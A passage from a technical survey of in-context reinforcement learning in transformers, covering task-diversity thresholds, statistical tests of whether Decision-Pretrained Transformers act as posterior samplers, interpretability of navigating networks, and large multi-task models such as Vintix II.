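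There is less agreement on why the transition occurs and whether it is permanent. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that one part of their small transformer memorises, another generalises, and the network relies on whichever learns faster. Memorising slows as the number of tasks grows, so a threshold can arise even if the network has the capacity to memorise every task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports the idea that memorising and generalising are separate processes. One change to training sped up memorising on a few tasks without affecting the general solution on many tasks. Another delayed the general solution without affecting memorising.

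If the outcome depends on which solution the network learns faster, it might use the general solution early in training and the memorising solution later. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) disputes Raventós and colleagues' claim that networks above the threshold only move towards ridge regression. It finds that they also keep moving towards the memorising solution, and predicts that they will reach it with enough training. Some of this movement is unavoidable because the two solutions become more alike as the number of tasks grows, but the network's position relative to the two solutions also shifted towards memorising. *Distinct mechanisms*, by contrast, estimates a second threshold at which the time needed to memorise becomes infinite. The two papers used different problems, so both could be right.

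Training on a new task in each record avoids the dispute. Lee and colleagues did this for bandits by drawing new mean rewards for each record, which gave the network about 80,000 different tasks. Dark Room had only 80 tasks, and training on them for much longer could in principle make the network worse at reaching held-out goals.

### The spread of the training tasks

The number of tasks matters less if they are all alike. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained networks on regression vectors from a cap on one side of a sphere and tested them on vectors from the opposite side. This is close to training on goals in the left half of Dark Room and testing in the right half. Networks trained on a small cap learned a specialised solution and failed on the other side. Those trained on caps with an angle of about 120 degrees or more learned a solution that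 worked over the whole sphere, and this threshold hardly changed with the number of dimensions.

So a transformer can succeed on tasks that had zero probability in its training distribution, if the training tasks are spread widely enough. But more diverse training tasks can lower or raise the test error, depending on how well the directions in which tasks vary match between training and testing. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* by deriving the exact error of a simplified transformer when these directions differ. Their measure of the match also predicted the performance of ordinary transformers.

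Evidence on decisions is coarser. *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023) trained transformers on games from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks, and tested them on five unseen games with one demonstration in the context. Returns rose as the number of training games increased from one to eight, then levelled off. Much of the success came from copying the demonstrated action whenever a demonstrated state recurred, which requires no exploration. When the test games were too different from the training games, the model could neither learn from the demonstration nor use what it had learned in training. *Vintix II* trained on hundreds of tasks and reports clear gains on held-out tasks.

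### Changes that more data can and cannot repair

The models perform well after a change if the quantities they extract from the record still identify the best action. This holds for averages when the noise is moderately different, and for counts of what each button did when the buttons are shuffled. The models earn somewhat less reward at first after such changes, but more data reduces the error.

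Models fail when evidence no longer means what it meant in training. A model that treats its own pulls as an expert's, falsified payouts as real or outdated results as current can become more confident in the wrong action as the record grows. Training on simulated examples of the problem helps, but on present evidence, including the results with adaptive attackers, it does not protect against other forms of the problem.

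The regression experiments are encouraging for goals outside the range of the training goals, but they leave out a difficulty that arises in decision tasks. A regression network receives informative examples regardless of its predictions, whereas an agent that predicts a goal on the left may never walk to the right and so never receive the evidence that would correct it. A direct test would train DPT on goals in part of a large room, varying both the number of goals and the area they cover. It would then test the agent on goals elsewhere in the room, measuring whether it returns to a reward that its context already contains and whether it finds one when the context is empty.

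## Tests of what the trained network computes

Very different calculations can earn nearly the same reward. On five-armed bandits, DPT, Thompson sampling and UCB had similar regret after 500 pulls, although UCB uses no prior and does not choose at random. To find out what a trained network computes, researchers have to compare its exact action probabilities with those a posterior sampler could produce, or examine and alter the network's internal calculations.

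### The same evidence in another form

Chen and colleagues start from a generous definition. A network counts as a posterior sampler if some prior and some fixed rule $K$ reproduce its action probabilities for every context:

$$\pi(a \mid D) = \int K(a \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the hidden quantities of the task, such as the arms' means. If $K$ picks the best arm for a given $\theta$, this is Thompson sampling. The prior can be any distribution, so a network that has learned a slightly wrong prior still fits the definition.

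From this definition they derive two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet. The first concerns contexts that carry the same evidence. In a bandit with normally distributed noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, the probability of a record depends on the means only through the number of pulls $N_a$ and the total payout $S_a$ of each arm:

$$p(D \mid \mu) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_a \mu_a S_a - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_a \mu_a^2 N_a\Big).$$

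Statisticians call such summaries, here each arm's pull count and total reward, sufficient statistics. If two records differ only in arm 3's rewards, which are 0.9 and then 0.3 in one and 0.6 twice in the other, the count is 2 and the total is 1.2 in both, so the posterior and a posterior sampler's action probabilities are also the same. The order of the pulls doesn't affect them either.

Chen and colleagues changed contexts in two ways that preserve these statistics. Sorting orders the pulls from lowest to highest payout. Replacement gives every pull of an arm a new payout, equal to the arm's average in that context plus random noise that sums to zero over the arm's pulls. For each kind of bandit, they drew 5,000 tasks with one context each, ran the network on the original and altered versions, and recorded the difference in the probability it gave each arm. They used a paired Hotelling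 test to check whether the average differences could all be zero, given how much the differences vary.

DPT failed every test in Gaussian, Bernoulli and linear bandits, with contexts of 25 to 500 pulls, whether it had gathered the contexts itself or been given them. Only sorting applies to Bernoulli bandits, because their payouts are always 0 or 1. Many of the p-values were below $10^{-100}$.

The most obvious explanation for the failures is that the network is sensitive to order. Chen and colleagues' DPT has learned position codes, which Lee and colleagues' original bandit model left out. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues removed the codes, let every position attend to every other, put the context into a standard order and averaged the final outputs over all the pulls. Sorting could then no longer affect the output, but the network still failed every replacement test, so order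 cannot be the only problem.

However, neither kind of altered context looks much like the training data. Random play would almost never produce a record of 500 pulls sorted from worst payout to best. The replacement test adds uniform noise between −1 and 1, which has a standard deviation of about 0.58, whereas payouts in training had a standard deviation of 0.3. A network could follow the posterior closely on ordinary records and still go wrong on these. Repeating the replacement test with noise of the size seen in training would help settle whether this happened.

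The replacement test also assumes that the network has the right noise model. A Bayesian who was unsure how noisy the payouts are would be right to trust an arm's average less when its payouts varied more. This Bayesian would fail the test despite sampling from a valid posterior, though not the posterior that fits the training data.

### Probabilities that should not drift

The second condition concerns future data. In the two-task bandit used earlier, arm 1 pays with probability 0.8 in task A and 0.4 in task B, and after one failure of arm 1 the probability of task A is 0.25. The next pull of arm 1 will therefore pay with probability $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. A payout would raise the probability of task A to 0.4, and a failure would lower it to 0.1. Since the two outcomes are equally likely, the average probability of task A after the pull is 0.25, the same as before it.

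This has to hold for any Bayesian learner and any amount of imagined data. If the average came to 0.35, the learner could already predict that it would come to favour task A more, and should do so now. In a posterior sampler, the action probabilities inherit this property, which is called the martingale property:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \,\big|\, D_n\big] = \pi(a \mid D_n).$$

$D_n$ is the present context, and $D_{n+m}$ is the same context after $m$ further pulls, with payouts drawn from the learner's own predictions.

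DPT predicts actions but not payouts, so it cannot produce such a continuation. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants with an added reward head, an output that predicts payouts. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its payout. GDPT predicts the next arm and payout in records of Thompson sampling, whether or not that arm was the best choice. For each setting, the researchers took one starting context, let the network extend it 5,000 times, and compared the average action probabilities at the end with those at the start.

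DPT′ failed all these tests. GDPT failed all of them in Gaussian and linear bandits. In Bernoulli bandits, it failed every test that started from a context it had been given and 13 of the 15 that started from a context it had gathered itself. Both variants also failed all the sorting and replacement tests, except those that the order-blind version of DPT′ passed by construction. Even so, GDPT closely followed Thompson sampling in Gaussian bandits, both in regret and in the quality of its choices from a fixed context. DPT′ came close there too, but only with fixed contexts.

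The result for DPT′ is weaker evidence than it seems, because a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail too. It learns the payout of the best arm, so the payout it simulates for any arm is what that arm pays when it is the best. In the two-task bandit, after one failure, it would simulate arm 1 as paying with probability 0.8, when the correct probability is 0.5. If it chose arms by posterior sampling and drew payouts this way, the average probability of task A would move from 0.25 to about 0.246 after one pull, and the errors can build up over hundreds of pulls.

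GDPT is the cleaner case because it learned from the payouts of whichever arm the player pulled. But the test depends on both its action probabilities and the payouts it generates, so slightly wrong payouts would produce drift even if the action probabilities were correct. GDPT's reward head assumes a normal distribution, which cannot exactly describe payouts of 0 and 1.

### How large the departures are

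A p-value depends on both the number of samples and the size of the effect. The Hotelling statistic is $T^2 = N\,\bar z^\top S^{-1} \bar z$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, $\bar z$ the average difference for all arms but one, and $S$ the covariance of the differences. Recovering $T^2$ from a p-value and computing $\sqrt{T^2/N}$ gives the average difference in standard deviations. With 5,000 pairs and five arms, the test detects average differences above about 0.04 standard deviations.

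DPT's result is 0.32 on sorted Gaussian contexts of 50 pulls that it had not gathered itself. With replaced payouts, the result is at least 0.53 in Gaussian contexts of 100 pulls or more, but only 0.08 in self-gathered linear-bandit contexts of 25 pulls. GDPT's drift in Bernoulli bandits was close to the limit of detection when the starting context had 50 pulls.

These figures are relative. An average difference of 0.32 standard deviations is tiny if the difference itself hardly varies from one context to another.

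In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, every arm has the same prior, so a network that treated all five arm numbers alike would give each arm an average probability of 0.2, both before and after sorting. It would normally pass the test no matter how strongly it responded to order. DPT must therefore have had biases towards particular arm numbers, which sorting and replacement altered. This is a departure from posterior sampling, but it is only weak evidence of how much order matters in a typical context.

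*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives an absolute figure for a related kind of network, transformers trained by reward on small diagnostic problems. The network must identify a hidden answer from four possibilities using six noisy tools, each of which carries a penalty for use. Reordering the evidence without changing the posterior shifted about 1.4 percent of the network's action probability from some actions to others. If DPT's departures are of this size, it approximates a posterior sampler well but fails an exact test.

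Some failure was to be expected, because no network with finite training will match a formula perfectly, and with enough samples any mismatch becomes statistically significant. The tests refute the claim that trained DPTs are exact posterior samplers, at least with the noise model of their training tasks. DPTs could still be approximate posterior samplers, but showing that requires measuring how far they are from posterior sampling on ordinary contexts. Chen and colleagues report that the action probabilities of DPT′ and GDPT differ from those of Thompson sampling in Gaussian bandits, even where performance is nearly the same.

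### What small departures cost

A network that always gave 1 percentage point too much probability to an arm whose mean is 0.2 below the best would lose 0.002 per pull, or 1 over 500 pulls. That would be a modest addition to DPT's total regret of 11.5 over 500 pulls in Sasnauskas and colleagues' test. Over 100,000 pulls, the same error would add 200 to regret, whereas exact Thompson sampling would have stopped making it long before then.

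Too little exploration can reduce reward just as much. If an arm has a 1 percent chance of being the best and the network gives it no probability, the network gains a little reward in 99 tasks out of 100 by avoiding that arm, but in the remaining task it may never try the best arm.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that both kinds of error can be serious. For any constant limit on the posterior's error, however small, some approximation within the limit makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a two-armed simulation, they set the posterior's width to 4.5 or 0.3 times its correct value. Both versions had higher regret over 100 rounds than exact Thompson sampling. The wide version kept exploring, and the narrow one mostly stayed with the worse arm, which the prior had favoured.

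Occasional random pulls can fix the second problem, as long as the approximation does not keep sampling arms that the posterior has ruled out. If the chance of a random pull in round $t$ is $1/t$, about seven of the first 500 pulls are random. Under Phan and colleagues' conditions, the average regret per round then goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

An error that shrinks as data accumulate adds less regret. In an example from *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020), an error that falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ with the number of pulls $n$ makes regret grow at least as fast as $T^{1-\alpha}$ over $T$ rounds. To keep regret near $\sqrt{T}$ in that example, the error has to fall at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. DPT's training does not guarantee this, and its standardised departures in Chen and colleagues' tests show no general decline between 50 and 500 pulls.

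These are worst cases, and a trained network's errors need not be the harmful kind. For short tasks there is also a bound in the other direction. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected scores of two players, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, differ by at most

$$B \min\Big\{1,\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid D_{t-1}),\, \pi'(\cdot \mid D_{t-1})\big)\Big\},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ the number of decisions, and TV the share of probability on which the two players disagree. A disagreement of 1.4 percent at each of five decisions can cost at most 7 percent of the range. After 72 decisions the bound reaches the whole range, so it offers no reassurance for a bandit with 500 pulls. On balance, small departures probably matter little over the lengths for which DPTs are trained, and could matter a great deal in much longer runs.

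### Inside a network that navigates

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained three-layer transformers by DPT's method and then examined how the models choose an action offline, from a record of another agent's exploration.

The first family of tasks is a 5 by 5 grid with one hidden reward. The agent sees each square as a list of ten numbers instead of coordinates. Fang and Rajan drew new lists for every task, with similar lists for neighbouring squares. The test tasks also had reward squares not used in training. The second family is mazes that branch like a tree, with up to 127 nodes in seven levels and a reward at the end of one branch. Fang and Rajan trained the network on incomplete trees and tested it on the full one.

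In the grid, the transformer earned close to the maximum once its context contained a single visit to the reward, even from squares at least six steps away. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, did clearly worse when trained to convergence on the same data. Q-learning started with no knowledge of grids, so the comparison mostly shows how much the transformer had learned in advance. In the tree mazes, the transformer needed a few visits to the reward rather than one.

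The network also found shortcuts. Fang and Rajan showed it a roundabout route to the reward in two fixed layouts, each with 100 different sets of square encodings. It took the shortest path in over 60 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent for random choice. Copying the recorded moves would not produce these shortcuts, which often passed through squares absent from the record.

Reinforcement learning textbooks divide methods into two classes. Model-free methods store an estimate of how much reward follows each state or action. Model-based methods learn where actions lead and use that knowledge to search for a route. Fang and Rajan looked for signs of both.

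For the first, they tried to read the value of the current state from the network's internal activity, using a linear formula, called a decoder, that they fitted on some tasks and tested on others. In the grid, the decoder recovered the value well, but it recovered a false value, based on straight-line distance to the reward, even better. The agent can't move diagonally, so a square three across and three up from the reward is six steps away, not 4.2. The better fit to the false value suggests that the decoder was picking up a map of the room. In the tree mazes, values were readable only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the agent from far away.

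If the network searched for a route when it had to act, it should need information about the states along the way. Fang and Rajan first tested this with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Transitions near the query state and near the reward contributed strongly, and those in between contributed little. Their second test used the transformer's attention. Each past transition occupies one position in the transformer, called a memory token, and the query state occupies the last position. They blocked the query's attention to all memory tokens involving a particular state on the route, one layer at a time, and measured how much the loss rose. Blocking intermediate states had almost no effect in either kind of task.

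Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither standard method. They contrast this with earlier work in which researchers, including Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues in 2016, inferred model-based planning from the behaviour of trained agents.

### Work done before the question arrives

Their alternative explanation is that much of the computation happens in advance, in the memory tokens. As information passes through the layers, each token comes to hold results computed from other transitions as well as its own. In the grid, a decoder could read a square's position and the direction from it to the reward by the second layer, using either the query or the memory tokens. Blocking the query's attention in that layer hurt performance only when the blocked tokens involved states near the query or the reward. They propose that the network places the squares on a map, works out the angle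 to the reward, and moves that way.

The tree mazes require a different computation. In the full tree, only the six nodes on the path from the root to the reward require a left or right turn. At nearly every other node, the best action is to go back towards the root, and the network does this by default when Fang and Rajan remove the rewards from its context. The network therefore has to determine whether it is on this root-to-reward path and, if so, which way to turn. Decoders could predict from a memory token whether its transition lay on that path. This worked near the two ends of the path in earlier layers, and also in the middle in later layers.

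Fang and Rajan forced the query in the last layer to attend only to memory tokens that involved its own state, and the output hardly changed. It also held up when they kept only the ones on the critical path, whether the recorded move went towards the reward or away from it. The output got worse when they kept only the ones off the path. So the tokens for a single state contain enough information to choose the turn, although the reward may be several steps away.

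The network is "not model-based" only in the narrow sense that it does not search for a route when it processes the query. Before the query arrives, it traces the path back from the reward and marks it in memory, which is a form of planning. The blocking experiment would not detect this planning, because the memory tokens could still exchange information among themselves.

The evidence for the angle is also less direct than the evidence for where the query attends, because Fang and Rajan read the angle from the network but did not change it to see whether the agent turned. A network's output may not depend on a value that can be read from it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found layers in which a belief was readable but editing it did not change the model's recommendation. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) replaced a transformer's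 internal belief with one from a different sequence, and the predictions then fitted that sequence almost as well as the unaltered network's predictions fitted its own.

The grid method works for new rewards and new encodings, so it does more than recognise stored tasks, but it is far from a general learning algorithm. Every grid had the same shape and no inner walls, so a network that heads straight for the reward would probably run into a wall if one were added. Liang and Lai's networks did learn a general rule, but they were trained to output that rule's exact update. Fang and Rajan's network was trained only to output good actions, and in an open room the angle to the reward is enough to choose them.

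### Agents that compute much like a Bayesian

Mikulik and colleagues studied recurrent networks in 2020 and reached a conclusion more favourable to the Bayesian account. In ten of their 14 tasks, the network predicts the next observation, such as the next toss of a biased coin. The other four are two-armed bandits, where they trained the networks to maximise reward, as in RL². All the tasks last 20 steps and are simple enough that the Bayes-optimal solution can be computed.

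The networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that solution. Mikulik and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities in prediction tasks but only the rewards in bandit tasks, because several bandit policies can be equally good.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared how the recurrent network and a Bayes-optimal player compute their outputs. In a Bernoulli bandit, the Bayes-optimal player has to remember only the number of successes and failures of each arm. The researchers trained a small auxiliary network to translate the recurrent network's memory into these counts, let the Bayesian player act on them, and compared its output with the recurrent network's. The outputs were nearly the same, so in computer science terms, one machine approximately simulates the other.

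The reverse translation, from the Bayesian's counts to the network's state, worked less well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this is because the recurrent network stores more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but can leave the network in two different states, and the counts alone can't determine which. Part of the failure may come from the method, which sets all but a few dimensions of the network's memory to their average values.

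Being able to translate a network's memory into the Bayesian player's proves little by itself. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks' memories translated well, probably because a large random network's memory differs for almost every history. The comparison is informative because the trained network's outputs also match the Bayesian player's.

### Why these results are compatible

Mikulik and colleagues' suspicion about coin tosses is similar to what Chen and colleagues later tested by sorting. In both cases, the network retains some trace of the order, which an exact Bayesian would discard. The studies' findings differ less than they seem to, because the studies used different standards. If two arms have estimated means of 0.61 and 0.60, a network that always picks the worse arm loses only 0.01 per pull, so it looks nearly perfect if we compare rewards but completely wrong if we compare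 the probabilities of choosing each arm.

The networks also had different targets. A Bayes-optimal player does not sample from its posterior, and it would fail the martingale test. After arm 1 fails in the two-task bandit, this player pulls arm 2 with certainty, then switches back to arm 1 if arm 2 fails twice. Its probability of choosing arm 1 is therefore zero now and positive on average later, even though its beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly. So failing the test does not show that a network handles evidence badly.

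Wu and colleagues distinguished what a network infers from how it acts. They trained one set of networks on the final score and another on rewards for immediate progress. A decoder could read the posterior from both about equally well, with normalised errors of 0.021 and 0.024. They then selected 1,024 situations in which a Bayesian who plans ahead would act differently from one who looks only one step ahead. The networks trained on the final score chose the planner's action in 89 percent of these situations, and the networks trained on immediate progress did so in 11 percent. When they raised the number of remaining tool calls from two to four, without changing the evidence or the available actions, the networks trained on the final score changed their choices much more than the others did. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) also changed the training objective, and obtained agents that respond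 to risk and to their own ignorance in ways that a Bayes-optimal agent does not.

Fang and Rajan's navigator is consistent with the same account. Once the record contains the reward, the posterior leaves almost no doubt about the goal, and an exact Bayesian agent would also walk straight there. Their experiments show how the network finds its route, but not how it would divide probability among possible goals before seeing a reward, which is where a posterior sampler would differ from other methods. Chen and colleagues measured that kind of uncertainty, but only in bandits, which have no route to find.

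## Training at scale across many domains

Pulling one of five bandit arms or walking across a small grid takes no skill once the agent knows which arm or square is best. With a robot arm, an agent that has identified the task still has to control the joints. Since 2025, researchers have trained single models on dozens to thousands of control tasks like this in simulation. The largest DPT among these models does well on many new tasks that closely resemble its training tasks. When a task requires exploration, it often fails unless someone supplies demonstrations.

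### Vintix: learning histories made from noise

*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) was the first to scale up algorithm distillation (AD). It trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on 87 tasks from four domains: a robot arm, a pair of robot hands, an industrial control problem, and simulated robots that walk, swim or balance.

AD needs complete learning histories, which are expensive to collect for so many tasks. Polubarov and colleagues therefore imitate them. They take a finished agent for each task, the demonstrator $\pi_D$, and blend its actions with random ones:

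$$a_t = (1-\varepsilon_t)\,\pi_D(s_t) + \varepsilon_t\, u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is a uniformly random action, and $\varepsilon_t$ falls from 1 to 0 over the record. The record begins with random play and ends with expert play, so it looks like a learning history, although no agent learned while producing it.

On its training tasks, Vintix started with an empty context and improved from episode to episode until it came close to the demonstrators. It also coped with moderate changes, such as 10 percent more or less gravity. It did much worse on new tasks. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator 100 percent, it reached 47 percent at unlocking a door with the robot arm and 31 percent at opening a door inward with the robot hands. It did no better than random play at picking objects from a bin, and worse than random play at handling a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that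 the model is "not yet capable" of significantly new tasks.

### Vintix II: relabelled actions and a flow-based head

*Vintix II*, which some of the same researchers presented at ICLR 2026, replaces AD with DPT. The model has 928 million parameters and was trained on 710 million transitions from 209 tasks in ten domains. The contexts come from the same noise procedure, but the model now learns to predict the action the demonstrator would take in the query state without noise. The order of the transitions in the context no longer matters, so the program shuffles them.

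The labels are only as good as the demonstrators, most of which are agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. For managing home energy use, the demonstrator is a solver that computes the best schedule for a whole month at once, and for some control problems it is a formula that uses variables hidden from the model.

The second change concerns the output. A robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, and a network that minimises squared error outputs their posterior mean, which may be a poor action in every possible task. Vintix II instead uses flow matching, a method for drawing samples from complicated distributions. The program draws a random starting point $x_0$ from a normal distribution and picks a point on the straight line from there to the label $a^*$:

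$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^*, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The output head $v_\eta$ learns the direction of travel at that point by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\eta(h, x_t, t) - (a^* - x_0)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the transformer's summary of the context and the query. To act, the program draws a new starting point and follows the learned directions in 32 small steps. The endpoint is the action.

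Suppose the action is one number, and the record leaves a 0.75 probability that the best action is −1 and a 0.25 probability that it is 1. A head trained with ordinary squared error would output the mean, −0.5. In the ideal flow, starting points above 0.67 end at 1 and those below it end at −1. A quarter of normal draws lie above 0.67, so the head chooses each action with its posterior probability, as Thompson sampling would. The flow loss is also a squared error, but it averages only over lines that pass through the same point at the same time. Near the end of the flow, nearly all the lines close to 1 lead to 1, so averaging them still gives a path that ends near 1.

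It is unclear how much this head contributes, because *Vintix II* does not compare it with a simpler one on the same data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) mentions a robot model that had similar success rates with absolute-error regression and with a diffusion head, which is similar to flow matching. That model learned to follow instructions on a standard benchmark, where there may be little doubt about the task. A head that can represent several possible actions should matter most while the agent is still uncertain about the task.

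Even a perfect head would not make Vintix II a posterior sampler in Lee and colleagues' sense. Their theorem requires the policy that generates the context to act without information about the task, but every demonstrator has that information. With 20 percent noise and actions between −1 and 1, a recorded action reveals the demonstrator's choice to within 0.25. The network can therefore learn to treat the actions in its context as slightly noisy guidance, which helps when the context holds demonstrations. When the model generates the context itself, treating its own actions this way could produce the delusions that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues described.

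*Vintix II* offers one piece of evidence for posterior sampling. As the model is given more transitions from a demonstrator (0, 10, 100 and 500), the actions it samples for a fixed query become more concentrated. But a network that recognises tasks or copies demonstrations would also become more certain. Chen and colleagues ran formal tests on bandits and found departures from posterior sampling that a plot of sampled actions could not reveal.

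### Scores on the held-out tasks

In the main test, the model received up to 2,500 transitions of demonstrations from each held-out task. It averaged 102 percent of the demonstrator's level in driving (MetaDrive), 100 percent in control theory problems (ControlGym), 92 percent in heating and cooling (SinerGym) and 78 percent in home energy use (CityLearn). These averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

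The paper's scores for individual tasks are more mixed. The table shows the number of tasks in which the model reached at least 75 percent of the demonstrator's level, first with demonstrations and then starting from an empty context.

| Domain | What is new in the held-out tasks | With demonstrations | From nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | road layouts | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| CityLearn | the last two months of a year's data | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
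| SinerGym | mixed weather instead of hot or cool | 10 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| ControlGym | another aircraft, cable and physical equation | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Industrial-Benchmark | higher values of one setting | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MuJoCo (moving robots) | gravity and viscosity | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | five manipulation tasks | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | six puzzles | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
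| HumEnv (humanoid body) | a pose and two movements | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | five two-handed tasks | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The model passed this mark in 29 of the paper's 46 held-out tasks with demonstrations and in 23 without them. The 46 tasks exclude the altered MuJoCo robots. In HumEnv, the model did poorly even on its training tasks, passing the mark in only four of 12.

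Researchers use "unseen" for very different gaps between training and testing. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of language-model agents, distinguishes new tasks in a familiar environment from entirely new environments. Nearly all of Vintix II's tests are of the first, easier kind. In CityLearn, the model trained on the first ten months of a year's data from five houses and was tested on the last two months from the same houses. Judging by the task names, two of the four held-out roads in MetaDrive also occur in training, with traffic cones added or removed.

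The model cannot be tested on a harder kind of unseen task, one whose observations and actions have a format that no training task shares. Tasks with the same format share an encoder, which turns their numbers into the transformer's input, and a decoder for the output. A task in a new format has neither. One held-out Bi-DexHands task, passing an object from hand to hand, had a new format, so the model could not attempt it and the paper counts its score as 0.

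### When scores do not depend on the context

*Vintix II* reports that starting without demonstrations worked as well as starting with them in eight of the ten domains, all except Meta-World and Bi-DexHands. The equal scores could mean that the model can usually find out for itself what a demonstration would have shown it, or that the context made no difference.

In Kinetix and HumEnv, the model did about equally badly both ways. In CityLearn, it scored about 80 percent in each held-out month both ways, against about 100 percent in the training months. A fixed policy that suits the training months and works fairly well in the held-out ones would give the same result.

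The MuJoCo scores are open to the same doubt. The demonstrator for balancing a pole scores 1,000 in the original simulation and 222 under altered physics, which suggests that nobody retrained it. If so, a model that ignores its context and acts like the original demonstrator would score 100 percent. The model also has little chance to notice the altered physics, because its context holds observations, actions and rewards in shuffled order, without the observation that followed each action. The researchers left out that observation because including it had no effect on performance in their experiments, which suggests that the model wasn't using its context to work out the laws of motion.

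Meta-World provides a better test of exploration. Each of its 45 training tasks, such as pushing a cup or pressing a button, can have its goal in many positions, and the researchers tested the model on positions absent from training. Without demonstrations, it averaged 85 percent but scored below 25 percent in nine of the tasks. In all nine, demonstrations raised it to the demonstrator's level. Because the model had practised all 45 tasks, it probably lacked knowledge of the goal rather than skill with the arm.

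This may be partly because the head draws a new starting point at every step. When either of two goals could be the right one, the arm can move toward one and then the other, as DPT does in the corridor with a goal at either end. Noisy demonstrations in the training contexts may add to the problem. Training the same model on contexts from random play would help to separate these causes. The paper concludes that such models exploit well but still have limited ability to explore.

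Vintix II explored no better than Vintix on the four new tasks that Polubarov and colleagues singled out. Without demonstrations, it scored about 20 percent at unlocking the door, compared with 47 percent for Vintix, and about 30 percent at opening a door inward. It still failed at the bin and kettle tasks. With demonstrations, it reached about 90 percent at unlocking the door. The comparison with Vintix is rough because Vintix II trained on far fewer goal positions in Meta-World.

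It also made its largest overall gains over its predecessor when given demonstrations, with increases of 63 percentage points on the new Meta-World tasks, 17 in Bi-DexHands and 4 on the altered MuJoCo robots. These gains do not establish that DPT scales better than AD, because the training target, output head, model size and amount of data all changed at once.

### How far copying goes

A much simpler method also makes good use of demonstrations. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) began with a program that isn't trained on other tasks. At each step, the program finds the most similar state in the demonstrations and repeats the action recorded there. On new robot-arm tasks and video games, it matched or beat large general-purpose agents, even after those agents had trained further on the same demonstrations.

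REGENT adds a transformer with 139 million parameters, trained on 14.5 million transitions. The transformer receives the 19 recorded states most similar to the current one and proposes an action. The final choice mixes this proposal with the copied action, which gets a weight of $e^{-10d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest recorded state on a scale from 0 to 1. The copied action has 82 percent of the weight at a distance of 0.02 and 5 percent at 0.3. REGENT consistently did better than copying alone, but without the copied action it acted at random in new environments. It also struggled with unfamiliar robot bodies and very long games.

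With demonstrations, Vintix II scored 8.2 percentage points higher than REGENT on the five new Meta-World tasks, and it needs no separate lookup. But the two tests differed. Vintix II had to match better demonstrators, which made its test harder, but its researchers kept the goal in the same place from one episode to the next, which made it easier because the demonstrations showed exactly where to go. A comparison with the copying program on the same demonstrations would be more informative. *Vintix II* does not include one, so we cannot tell from its scores with demonstrations how much the model does beyond skilful copying.

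### More data and more environments

Vintix II was trained on less than one transition per parameter. The Vintix II paper notes that large language models train best with about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. If the same ratio held for transitions, which nobody has established, the model would need 26 times as much data.

*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (Kulak, 2026) comes closer to that amount. An automatic pipeline trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on about 3,000 environments from public software libraries, including simulations of driving, trading, stock control and computer security. The pipeline kept the runs that had clearly improved and ended close to the best score, then labelled every recorded observation with the action the fully trained agent would take. This took 12 weeks on four servers and produced 9.3 billion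 transitions, about 30 for each of the model's 308 million parameters.

The resulting model, LDM-v0, reached at least 80 percent of the agents' level in more than 1,600 environments and matched them in about 1,000. All of these environments were in its training data, and Kulak leaves open whether the model learned strategies that transfer or mainly behaviour specific to each environment. Performance rose with model size up to 308 million parameters and then seemed to level off at 736 million, though the largest model also trained with smaller batches. In use, the model always takes the action it rates highest, so it lacks even the exploration that sampling would provide.

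Long episodes are another obstacle, because few of them fit in the context. Vintix II's context holds 4,096 transitions, which covers 40 episodes in Meta-World but fewer than six one-month episodes in CityLearn. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) stores past experience outside the context and retrieves only the stretches that resemble the current situation. In grid worlds, it did better than earlier methods with a fraction of the context length.

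### Training on reward at scale

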